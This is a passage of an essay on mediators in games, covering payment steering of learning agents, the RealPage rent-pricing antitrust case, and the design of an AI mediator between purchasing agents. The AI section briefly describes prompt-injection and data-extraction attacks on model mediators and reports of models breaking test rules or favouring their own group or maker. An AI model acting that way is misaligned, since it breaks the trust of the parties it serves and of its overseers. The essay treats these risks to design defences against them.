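|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.7 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. Hunters who are used to hunting hare may stay there, because one who switches alone gets nothing. A mediator can change this by promising to pay 1 to anyone who hunts stag while the other hunts hare. A hunter who hunts stag then gets 1 whatever the other does, while one who hunts hare gets at most 0.7. Once both hunt stag, the mediator pays nothing.

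Real players may need time to learn this. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned in total by using the best fixed strategy in every round, given what the others did. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero, and many standard learning programs have this property.

With the promise in place, each round of hunting hare adds at least 0.3 to a player's regret, compared with always hunting stag. If each player's regret after T rounds is at most √T, each has hunted hare at most √T/0.3 times, which is 333 times after 10,000 rounds. The mediator pays only when exactly one of them hunts hare, so by then it has paid at most 667 in total, or 0.067 per round. After a million rounds, the average is at most 0.0067.

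*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to other games. In a one-shot game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the mediator picks a target equilibrium and promises to pay 1 to any player who sticks to it when somebody else doesn't. This may leave a player indifferent between the target and another action, so the mediator adds a small bonus for following the target. A larger bonus makes players settle sooner but costs more. Over T rounds, a bonus of order T^(-1/4) balances the two. Both the average payment and the gap between actual play and the target then shrink at that rate, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

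The total payment still grows, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it must. If the total budget is fixed, no-regret learners in some games can hold out until it is spent and play the worse equilibrium from then on.

The average payment can fall to zero only because the target is already an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 3 from defecting against a cooperator. To sustain cooperation there, a mediator would have to pay each player at least 1 in every round.

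To reach equilibria in which players randomize, the mediator also needs to give advice. Zhang and colleagues treat the advice as part of the game and make obedience the target. In Chicken, for example, the mediator could deal the three cards and compensate a driver who obeyed when the other didn't. A credible promise of compensation would reduce the effect of the doubts about other people that led Cason and Sharma's subjects to disobey.

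Games with several stages are harder because the mediator may see only the moves players make, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. Zhang and colleagues show that, in that case, no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for every game. If the promised payment can grow in proportion to T^1/8, the gap shrinks at the rate T^-1/4 and the average payment at the slower rate T^-1/8.

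### Learning what the players want

These methods assume that the mediator knows the players' payoffs. Raising the payment for an action until a player takes it may not reveal them, because a no-regret learner also responds to payments it received long ago. If the learner has so far done better than every fixed action would have, it can play badly for many rounds without any regret.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, solve this by having the mediator adjust its payments to offset the player's preference. Suppose a player gets 0.4 more from A than from B. After each round, the mediator lowers the payment for the action the player just chose and raises the payment for the other. The average payments approach 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, and the mediator can infer the size of the player's preference from the difference.

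With several players, the mediator studies one at a time and pays the others to play fixed actions. It also signals to players when it is testing their own payoffs, so that what they learned in other rounds doesn't interfere. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and also with the number of combinations of actions, which is already 1,024 for ten players with two actions each.

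The mediator can then compute which outcome is best for it after payments and steer the players there. Its average result falls short of the best possible by order T^-1/4. The payments need not shrink to zero here, because the mediator may be willing to keep paying for an outcome worth more to it than it costs.

Yorulmaz and Başar combine learning and steering in games with several stages, where the mediator sees only one outcome per round. To learn how much worse an action is than the player's best one, the mediator tests two payments for taking it. If the difference could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the mediator starts with payments of 0.25 and 0.75. If the player usually takes the action at 0.75 but rarely at 0.25, the mediator narrows the range and repeats the test within it.

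After t rounds, the mediator has used about t^(3/4) of them for these tests, or about 32,000 of the first million. In the other rounds, it gives advice and pays the players to follow it, refining the advice as its estimates improve. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the players' disobedience and the mediator's shortfall from its best equilibrium both shrink at the rate T^(-1/4), and average payments shrink at the rate T^(-1/8). Halving the bound on payments therefore takes about 256 times as many rounds.

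They tested the method on the stag hunt and on Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, with learning programs as players. In the stag hunt, the players began to obey after the first few updates, while the advice took longer to improve. All three measures also fell in poker after an unsettled start. The published curves cover only the steering rounds, so they leave out what the mediator paid during the tests.

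### Players who don't learn as expected

The rates depend on players learning separately in each context, a label that the mediator shows them. A player must start afresh when it sees a new label and resume where it left off when it sees an old one. This keeps the payments used in tests from affecting behavior in the steering rounds. A person would probably carry lessons from one context to another, and so would a program that used the same neural network for all of them.

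The no-regret assumption covers players who keep adapting to one another, so the steering results still hold when behavior is non-stationary, whereas a trained mediator's experience might no longer apply. But the assumption rules out players who accept regret to manipulate the mediator. Suppose the mediator wants a player to choose B, and the player prefers A by 0.4. By acting as if it preferred A by 0.8, the player could get the mediator to pay it twice as much as necessary. It would lose some payoff during the tests but gain 0.4 in every later round.

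Players could also collude. With two players and a million rounds, the mediator in Yorulmaz and Başar's algorithm promises a player who obeys when the other doesn't about 90 times the highest payoff in the game. In the stag hunt, the players could take turns disobeying and average about 45 each per round, compared with about 1.2 if both always obeyed. Neither would be a no-regret learner, because each could have earned slightly more by always obeying, given the other's moves.

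Players must also believe the promise. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026), which applies Monderer and Tennenholtz's approach to public transport, explicitly assumes that they do and notes that cities already promise payments in performance-based contracts. A promise of 90 times the highest payoff is harder to believe, even if the mediator expects to pay it rarely. The mediator's payments may also compete with payments between players. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), players pay one another's learning programs to behave differently.

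### Whose equilibrium is it?

A mediator that wants to maximize the players' welfare can't learn what their welfare is from their responses to payments alone. Their choices show how much each player gains by changing its own action, but not how much it gains from what the others do. Suppose that, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, we subtract 2 from a player's payoff whenever the other cooperates. Defecting still beats cooperating by 1, so the players behave exactly as before. But each player now gets 0 from mutual cooperation, less than the 1 it gets from mutual defection. The mediator therefore needs another source of information about welfare. In their stag hunt experiment, Yorulmaz and Başar made the players' average payoff the mediator's goal.

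The theory allows goals other than welfare. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a game in which two players get 1 each if they choose the same action and lose 1 each if they don't. A mediator designed to hurt them could toss a separate coin for each player to decide which action to recommend. Neither player could gain by disobeying alone, and both would average 0. Payments alone can't steer the players to this equilibrium, but payments and advice together can, at an average cost that shrinks to zero.

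Players can refuse to delegate to a trained mediator that serves them badly. Duffy and Feltovich's subjects similarly protected themselves by ignoring much of the harmful device's advice. Payments can remove this protection by making obedience each player's best choice, even when everyone would be better off if they all ignored the mediator.

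## Shared pricing software as a mediator among competitors

RealPage, a US software company, recommends rents for millions of apartments that belong to competing landlords. Antitrust lawyers call this kind of arrangement "hub-and-spoke" because the competitors, the spokes, each deal with the same hub instead of with one another. If the landlords have agreed among themselves to follow RealPage's recommendations, they are fixing prices. Such an agreement is hard to prove because the landlords may never speak to one another.

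### Reports, recommendations and obedience

The software works much like the mediator in a communication equilibrium. Landlords send it private data, and it returns a recommended rent to each.

Landlords' reports to the software are harder to falsify than reports to an ordinary mediator, because the software draws on records of actual leases. This largely removes the honesty constraint. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, cite the complaint in which the US Justice Department says that RealPage also makes over 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about rents and occupancy.

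The design also encourages obedience. Clients can set the software to accept recommendations automatically. They can accept many at once but must decline them one by one. A manager who wants a different rent may also have to argue with a RealPage pricing adviser. Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of recommendations (Calder-Wang and Kim 2026, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*). This high acceptance rate doesn't show that the landlords are colluding, since a manager would also accept good advice about demand for a single building.

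If two landlords with identical apartments competed only once, neither would follow advice to charge a high rent, because charging slightly less would win all the tenants. Something outside the one-shot game must therefore sustain high rents. Landlords who expect to compete for years may fear that undercutting will start a price war, if rivals or the vendor can see the lower rent. Making recommendations tedious to override also helps keep rents high. Accepting recommendations automatically resembles delegating the decision to the software, but it isn't a binding commitment if the landlord can switch it off.

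### A vendor that hides strong demand

Sugaya and Wolitzky show how a vendor can help firms collude by telling them less. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to produce. Customers buy s − p units at price p, where s is 4, 8 or 12 with equal probability in each period. Only the vendor observes s, and it recommends a price to the firms. The cheaper firm serves all the customers, and firms with equal prices split the sales. Each firm values profit in the next period at 60% of the same profit now. If either firm undercuts the recommended price, both charge zero from then on.

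Let V be the firms' average total profit per period. A firm that undercuts by a cent gains the other firm's half of today's profit but loses V/2 in every later period, a loss worth 0.6/(1 − 0.6) × V/2 = 0.75V today. Both firms therefore obey as long as today's total profit is at most 1.5V.

A monopolist would charge 2, 4 or 6, depending on demand, and earn 4, 16 or 36. If the vendor reveals demand, the firms can't sustain a price of 6. Undercutting would gain 18 and cost only 14 in future profit. They have to drop the price to 2 when demand is strong. The vendor can do better by revealing only whether demand is weak, and recommending 5 whenever it isn't:

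| Demand | Price if revealed | Total profit | Price if partly hidden | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak (s = 4)** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Medium (s = 8)** | 4 | 16 | 5 | 15 |
| **Strong (s = 12)** | 2 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| **Average** | 2.67 | 13.33 | 4 | 18 |

A firm that is told "5" expects to gain 12.5 by undercutting and to lose 13.5 later, so it follows the recommendation. If it knew that demand was strong, it would expect to gain 17.5 and would undercut. The software therefore recommends the same price at medium and strong demand, even though this price is higher than a monopolist would choose at medium demand.

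Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that when products are identical, the most profitable policy always reveals demand below some cutoff and hides it above. Obstacles to overriding recommendations can serve the same purpose as secrecy. In the example, if overriding a recommendation cost a firm 4, the vendor could reveal everything and still sustain the monopoly price at every level of demand.

Cartels have used similar methods without software. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe how members of a European graphite cartel passed around a calculator, into which each secretly entered its own sales. The members saw only the total, so each could work out its own market share but not anyone else's. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that better information can hurt a cartel by helping its members find more profitable ways to cheat. A mediator can help a cartel more by sending each firm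 a private signal than by telling them all the same thing, because a firm that is unsure what its rivals will charge doesn't know how far it must cut its price to undercut them. In 2024, Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky worked out the best such scheme for firms that know demand.

It is less clear that RealPage hides information for this reason. According to the Justice Department's complaint, a revenue manager at one of the landlords told a property owner that RealPage anonymized rivals' data because of the risk of collusion. Sugaya and Wolitzky say they have no direct evidence of another motive. They also find that full disclosure is best for the firms when products differ and demand is linear. Apartments differ in location and quality, so secrecy may matter less for landlords than for the firms in the example.

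### What the vendor gains

A vendor wants to sell software, not to maximize its clients' total profit. Harrington's *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022) models a market in which each firm decides independently whether to buy. The vendor can charge only for the extra profit a client earns by using the software. Raising all its clients' prices would also help a firm that didn't subscribe, so the vendor concentrates on matching prices to demand. Harrington finds that this raises industry profit and leaves consumers worse off without reducing competition.

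Harrington (2025), in *An economic test for an unlawful agreement*, compares this with a case in which firms coordinate their decisions to adopt the software. The vendor then acts like a cartel manager and maximizes the firms' joint profit. The firms commit to following its recommendations, so the vendor is in effect a delegation mediator. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that even without such an agreement, a vendor might recommend coordinated prices to keep existing clients, because the gains grow as more firms join.

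Correlated prices are not enough to tell which kind of vendor firms are using. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal show in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* that pooling data makes each firm's price respond more to its rivals' demand, which makes prices more correlated.

### Evidence from US apartments

Calder-Wang and Kim combined annual rents and occupancy rates in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 with a hand-compiled record of which management companies used pricing software. By 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings, about a quarter of which used pricing software. Nearly all of those used one of two products, RealPage's YieldStar or Lease Rent Option (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017.

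They first compared buildings in the same market. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies than those without it. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Coordination would not have lowered rents in the recession, so this pattern is good evidence for the vendors' claim that the software tracks demand better than managers do.

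They also found that the software's users charged higher rents and had more vacancies in neighborhoods where more buildings used it. Better tracking alone should instead move rents and occupancy in the same direction. But higher costs in those neighborhoods could also explain the higher rents and vacancies.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand in ten cities to separate the effect of coordination on rents from the effect of costs. A typical building that raises its rent by 1% alone loses about 3.3% of its tenants, but if all the buildings in the data do so, they lose only about 1.3%. Landlords who maximize their joint profit will therefore charge more than landlords who compete. The researchers calculated what landlords' costs must have been to produce the observed rents, first assuming joint profit maximization and then assuming competition. They then tested which set of costs was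 more plausible, given that a building's costs shouldn't depend on how closely its rivals resemble it.

Between 2009 and 2017, joint profit maximization fit the data better than competition did among users of the same product, but there was no significant evidence of coordination between YieldStar users and LRO users. For the two years after the merger, the test could not distinguish full coordination from competition.

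The estimated difference in rent was about $25 per unit per month in 2019. Across 4.2 million units, that is $1.26 billion a year, though the paper gives $1.5 billion. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. Its estimate was $70 per unit per month and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. But it relied on demand estimates from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, which they have since revised substantially.

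Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software's code, and their result doesn't show that anyone meant to coordinate. A vendor that underestimated how readily tenants move elsewhere would also recommend rents that were too high. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a test that uses Bayes correlated equilibrium to check whether any information the landlords might have shared could explain their rents without collusion.

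Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, argue that landlords would gain little by coordinating. US apartments were 94.3% occupied in February 2026, and a nearly full building can't take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, so there is little competition for coordination to eliminate. Better forecasts may even lower rents, because a landlord who is more certain about future demand has less reason to keep a unit empty in the hope of a better offer. Two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

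Their argument could explain why the estimated effect is only about 1.5% of rent, far below that of a typical cartel. It fits the neighborhood results less well. If better forecasts were the main effect, occupancy should have been higher where the software was more common, but it was lower. Overall, the evidence suggests that the software both tracks demand better and raises rents modestly through coordination, though the second effect is less certain.

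### The law in December 2026

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the department settled with the company in November 2025. As Doane and colleagues describe the terms, RealPage may use only data at least twelve months old and may not model markets smaller than a state. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether it had broken the law. Doane and colleagues object that the terms also prevent landlords from using current data to compete more closely.

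States told a federal court that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage didn't end their own case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. In the renters' own lawsuit, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, Strupp (2026) reported in November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

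In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 against hotel guests who had sued a software vendor and several Las Vegas hotels. It held that the hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The guests had not claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and on appeal they had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves. The ruling therefore protects firms that independently buy the same advice, but it is less of a guide to cases where a vendor combines rivals' private data.

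US courts usually condemn price-fixing outright, but judge most other business arrangements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm. The National Apartment Association (2026) and other real estate groups want federal agencies to confirm that the rule of reason applies to pricing software. They point out that the Supreme Court recognized the benefits of sharing market information as early as 1925. The request is reasonable for software that helps a landlord respond to a recession, but a court would still have to find out whether the software also coordinates rents.

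McQuade (2025) argues in the *Iowa Law Review* that existing antitrust law doesn't deal adequately with RealPage's system. Harrington's *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* also finds the law inadequate, and notes that a vendor may have reason to recommend high prices without its clients' knowledge. In that case there may be no agreement between competitors for a court to find.

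Some states have changed their laws. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids firms from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing others into adopting its recommended prices. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get such cases past the first stage. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing but goes further. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that combines data from several owners count as having made an illegal agreement. RealPage has challenged the New York law as unconstitutional.

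EU law can hold the mediator itself liable. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm that had helped run cartels in markets where it sold nothing itself. In the *Eturas* case a year later, the court held that travel agencies could be liable for a limit on discounts in their shared booking system if they knew about it and didn't object. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines list providers of optimization tools among the third parties through which competitors may exchange information illegally.

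### The people outside the game

The mediation value counts only the players' payoffs, and so would any similar measure of the vendor's success. Renters aren't players, because they don't report to the vendor or receive its advice. In the example with two firms, customers' benefit is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. The table shows the averages when the firms sustain the most profitable prices they can:

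| What the vendor reveals | Firms' total profit | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 16 | 13.3 |
| **Everything** | 13.3 | 20 |
| **Only whether demand is weak** | 18 | 10.3 |
| **Only whether demand is strong** | 12 | 21.8 |

Of the four policies, the one that is best for the firms is worst for customers. The last policy is best for customers because the firms have to cut their price to about 1.76 when they learn that demand is strong. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that, with linear demand, the best policy for customers generally takes this form. But the firms would earn more with no information at all, so they wouldn't pay a vendor to provide this information.

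## What an AI system would need to be a trusted mediator between AI agents

The pricing software in the previous section advises people, but companies can also let AI agents buy and sell for them. A language model could mediate between those agents. It would have to do the same jobs as any other mediator, and it is better suited to some than to others.

### Two purchasing agents

Suppose two firms use AI agents to order from the same supplier, which has four truckloads to sell this month. A small order is one truckload and a large order is three. If both agents order large, the supplier can't fill the orders and cancels both. If only one orders large, the other firm's truckload arrives late. Each firm's need is routine or urgent with equal probability, independently of the other's, and only its own agent knows which. One firm's payoffs are:

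| | Other orders small | Other orders large |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine firm orders small** | 6 | 2 |
| **Routine firm orders large** | 7 | 0 |
| **Urgent firm orders small** | 6 | 2 |
| **Urgent firm orders large** | 12 | 0 |

A routine firm has the same payoffs as a driver in Chicken. A mediator that knew both firms' needs could tell both to order small if both were routine, give the large order to the urgent firm if only one was urgent, and toss a coin for the large order if both were urgent. The firms' total payoff would average 13.5. A routine firm told to order small would obey, like a driver advised by the three equally likely cards, unless it found out that the other firm was routine too.

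This rule fails if the mediator has to rely on the firms' claims. A routine firm gets 4 on average by being honest and 5.75 by claiming to be urgent. A more cautious rule works:

- If both report routine needs, both order small with probability 2/3. Otherwise a coin decides which of them orders large.
- If only one reports an urgent need, it gets the large order with probability 3/5, and the other firm gets it otherwise.
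- If both report urgent needs, a coin decides.

A routine firm then gets 4.75 whether it lies or not. An urgent firm gets 7.5 if it is honest and at most 7.4 from any combination of lying and disobeying. (Lowering 3/5 to 0.595 makes honesty strictly better for both.) The total averages 12.25, so being able to check the firms' needs would raise the average by 1.25.

### Drawing at random

Language models are bad at following stated odds. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. In a problem that called for a 40–60 mix, the models worked out the right proportions and then failed to follow them. A mediator that did this would always give the large order to the urgent firm instead of three times in five, so routine firms would start to lie.

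In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) show how an opponent can exploit this. They told Gemini models to guard one of four servers, choosing each equally often. An attacker should succeed 75% of the time against a guard that chooses perfectly at random. Against three Gemini 3 models, the best attack would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time. On *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), which has 448 sampling problems, no model passed more than 40%. GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, in tests that mostly didn't let them reason first.

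The bias can also depend on details that a player controls. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered "tails" when asked in English for a coin toss, but leaned toward "heads" when asked in French. An agent could therefore try to influence the draw by choosing the language of its report.

Newer models may do better, and prompting can help. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has a model write a random-looking string and then calculate its choice from the string, which brings capable models close to the requested odds. But the other players can't check that the model didn't pick the string to produce a particular choice.

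Having something outside the model make the random draw is simpler. Gu and colleagues found that capable models reliably turn a random number into the right choice if somebody else supplies the number. Letting the model write its own sampling code is riskier. In their tests, the code usually set no seed (the starting value for a random number generator), and the environment that ran it seems to have used the same seed each time. Telling the model to use the current time as the seed corrected the odds, but an agent that could guess the time could then predict the draw. Gu and colleagues recommend an outside sampler that keeps its state between calls. Alternatively, each agent could supply a secret number, as in a jointly controlled lottery, as long as each agent also uses a proper random number generator.

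### Keeping reports private

A mediator that reads contracts or order books could reveal their contents in its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, had small open models compare several parties' private lists. Without defenses, hostile queries extracted private entries in 49% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. Training the models to resist such queries and adding a second model to check and rewrite the answers cut this to 2–4%. An agent that can keep trying would probably still extract a private entry, though Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible.

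In the purchasing task, the mediator needs to send each agent only one word, "small" or "large". A filter that blocks everything else prevents the mediator from leaking an order book. It doesn't protect against an agent hiding instructions to the mediator in its own documents, because a successful instruction would only change which of the two words the mediator sends.

### Honest reports in large games

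With many players, privacy can give each of them a reason to be honest. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, prove this for mediators that don't know how likely the different types are. Their mediators satisfy joint differential privacy, which limits how much one player's report can affect the advice to everyone else. For any two reports r and r′ that player i might send, and any set B of possible advice to the other players,

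P(others' advice is in B | r) ≤ e^ε · P(others' advice is in B | r′) + δ,

where ε and δ are small. Player i's own advice may depend on its report in any way.

Suppose that when players report honestly, the mediator computes an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than η by changing its action. A player's lie barely changes what the others do, and an honest player already receives advice that is nearly a best reply to their actions. A player can therefore gain at most η + U(ε + δ + β) by lying and then disobeying, where U is the highest possible payoff and β is the probability that the mediator fails to find an equilibrium. For example, if a navigation app can save a driver up to 60 minutes and ε is 0.05, the privacy term adds at most three minutes to what the driver could gain by lying, ignoring δ and β.

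For congestion games on a road network, the mediator simulates drivers who keep switching to better routes. These drivers see only traffic counts for each road with random noise added. In a large game, one driver hardly affects another's journey, so each simulated driver switches only a few times, and a little noise is enough to hide any one driver's report. The amount a player can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/4) for n players, so halving it takes about 16 times as many players.

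The mediator has to compute a Nash equilibrium here, because in a correlated equilibrium a player who lies might receive advice that reveals more about what others will do. Such advice made it worthwhile for a driver in Chicken to pose as a gambler. For large games in general, Kearns and colleagues rely on a "strong" mediator, which can verify the type of any player who chooses to use it.

None of this helps two purchasing agents much, because each firm's report has to change the other's advice substantially for the mediator to give scarce capacity to the firm that needs it. An AI system could instead help as a strong mediator, one that checks each firm's claim against that firm's order book.

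The mediator doesn't need to judge every claim correctly. Suppose that when it catches a false claim of urgency, it tells the liar to order small and the other firm to order large, which gives the liar a payoff of 2. A routine firm then prefers honesty as long as the mediator catches at least 47% of false claims. But wrongly rejecting an urgent firm's claim would be harmful. An agent that could test its documents on a copy of the model might also find some that always pass.

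### Proving which rule ran

Agents also need to know the probabilities the mediator uses to choose its advice. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (2026) shows that a mediator can mislead agents by disclosing only some of them. In one example, two firms in a game of Chicken follow advice to stay small every time because each wrongly believes that the other may be about to expand, and both gain from the mistake. In another, players who want to match each other follow advice that makes them mismatch every time. An AI mediator should therefore publish its rule for choosing advice and prove that it followed that rule.

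One way is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result, so agents can check it remotely. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how attestation now covers the main processor and the AI chips together. In Duddu and He's tests, it added less than 0.2% to the running time.

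The agents then have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its signing keys. It also describes an earlier attack that obtained an Intel attestation key by probing a machine's memory. An operator with such a key could sign false statements about what it was running, so neither purchasing firm should host the mediator.

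A zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced the answer avoids this reliance on hardware. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, using a system from 2024. The proof in *Sable* (November 2026) takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is about 0.02 seconds per token, or a little over three minutes for an order book of 10,000 tokens.

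*Sable* doesn't yet hide the inputs, but it reports that a rival system, FlashProve, does so with similar overhead per active parameter. A purchasing decision can easily wait a few minutes. But neither a proof nor an attestation shows that the model judged the order book correctly.

### A model as the trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model where people would otherwise need a trusted person or a cryptographic protocol. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, and which inputs and outputs are allowed. The model must keep nothing from one case to the next. For example, two research groups could submit their project lists and receive only a yes or a no on whether they are working on the same problem.

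Secure computation could in theory run the same model without any trusted machine. Duddu and He cite a figure of about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so the order book would take over a month. Proving that a model ran correctly takes much less time than running it on inputs that nobody can see.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach replaces proofs of secrecy and correctness with weaker, practical assurances. Full attestation also requires letting everyone inspect the model, and anyone with a copy can search privately for inputs that fool it.

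In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to check that a coloring of a network never gave neighboring points the same color. It was right only 35% of the time, but it wrote correct code for the task more often than that. The model is long out of date, but code is still the better choice for any part of a mediator's job that can be specified exactly, because it is cheaper to run and easier to check.

### Taking sides

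A proof that the agreed model ran doesn't rule out that the model favors one of the agents. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that language models can prefer text associated with themselves, either because they recognize it or because its style is familiar. A mediator might therefore accept claims more often from a purchasing agent built on the same model. Removing the agents' names wouldn't remove their style, but having them submit forms instead of prose would help.

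*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested 18 models in about 4,400 small simulated societies. A bare group label had little effect once an agent had to give something up to favor its group. Agents favored their group mainly because they had seen its members favor one another. This is another reason for a mediator to keep no memory of earlier deals, although without that memory it can't learn which agents lie.

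The mediator's owner may have interests too. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) finds that some AI systems play down their own makers' controversies. If the owner also sells purchasing agents, its customers' rivals have good reason to worry that the mediator will favor those customers. They can test it by swapping the two firms' documents and checking that the recommendations swap too. The test needs enough runs to allow for the random draw.

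A mediator might also break its rules for reasons unrelated to either agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examines cases in which models went outside the permitted scope of a test or did something its rules explicitly forbade, without being prompted to cheat. Mediation is a different task, but such cases are a good reason to give a mediator as few powers as possible.

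### Whether agents obey

There is little evidence on whether language-model agents follow private, correlated recommendations. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) collected 201,600 one-shot choices from GPT-5 models and fitted a version of correlated equilibrium that allows some disobedience to them. But the models received no recommendations before choosing, so the results don't show whether they would follow a mediator's.

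Other experiments avoid the problem of obedience by making agreements binding. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a mediator proposes a trade to two AI agents, and the trade happens only if both accept. When the mediator knew exactly what the goods were worth to each agent, the agents came close to the highest possible total gain. When it knew little, they did better by negotiating directly, because they could learn from each other's offers. The mediator and both agents were copies of the same model, so the results may not apply to agents from rival companies.

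A better test would repeat Duffy and Feltovich's experiment with AI agents, giving them good, harmful and non-equilibrium advice. AI agents might well obey good advice more often than people do, since they can check the incentives themselves. Each agent would still need to expect the other to obey, as Cason and Sharma's subjects did when paired with robots. A firm could give other agents similar assurance by proving what software its agent runs.

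### Three ways to split the capacity

The purchasing agents could use an AI mediator that reads their order books, a protocol with no mediator, or an AI that only proposes a rule for simple code to run. The figures below hold if every part works as intended. The last column shows the average number of truckloads, out of four, left for other buyers.

| Design | Firms' total payoff | Truckloads left |
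|---|---|---|
| **AI mediator** that verifies urgency | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| **No mediator:** coin toss | 11.5 | 0 |
| **No mediator:** cryptographic protocol using the cautious rule | 12.25 | 0.33 |
| **AI proposes, code runs** the cautious rule | 12.25 | 0.33 |

The AI mediator does best because it can check evidence that the other designs can't use. It can also handle needs that don't fit a form, such as those of a customer who will accept a late delivery at a discount. But the firms have to trust its judgment, its host and each other's documents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also raises the question of who should answer for an AI arbiter's flawed judgment. This would matter if, for example, the mediator accepted a forged order book and another firm lost its large order as a result.

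Without a mediator, the agents can toss a coin by ordinary talk to decide who orders large. To use the cautious rule, they need a cryptographic protocol. The rule is a small table, so the protocol takes little computation, and no third party learns either firm's needs. As in Chicken, each agent can deter the other from quitting by threatening to order large. But the agents can't verify urgency, and an outsider such as a regulator may have no record of what they agreed.

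In the third design, an AI searches for a good rule and the agents check it before accepting. Each type of firm has only seven ways to deviate, so an agent can check them all instantly. The AI never sees a report or makes a draw, and its motives hardly matter once the agents have checked the rule. The rule could still favor one firm, so the agents should also compare it with other proposals. The language models in CoopEval likewise proposed simple mediators that software then ran.

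The code still needs somewhere private to run, since a smart contract can't keep reports secret by itself. The check is also only as accurate as the payoffs and odds that go into it. For example, if urgent needs are more common than the firms assume, a firm may do better by lying.

I think the third design is best for a routine purchase. The AI mediator's advantage is about 10% of the total payoff, and a few bad judgments or successful forgeries could cancel it. The AI mediator becomes more attractive when the facts are too varied for a form and a mistake is easy to reverse.

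The table's ranking for the firms matches the ranking for other buyers, but it need not. Suppose only one firm is urgent. Giving it the large order raises the firms' total from 12 to 14 but uses two truckloads that other buyers could have had. If those buyers value each truckload at more than 1, the combined total for firms and buyers would be higher if both firms ordered small. No design in the table accounts for the value to other buyers, and the urgent firm would ignore advice to order small because it could get 12 instead of 6 by ordering large.

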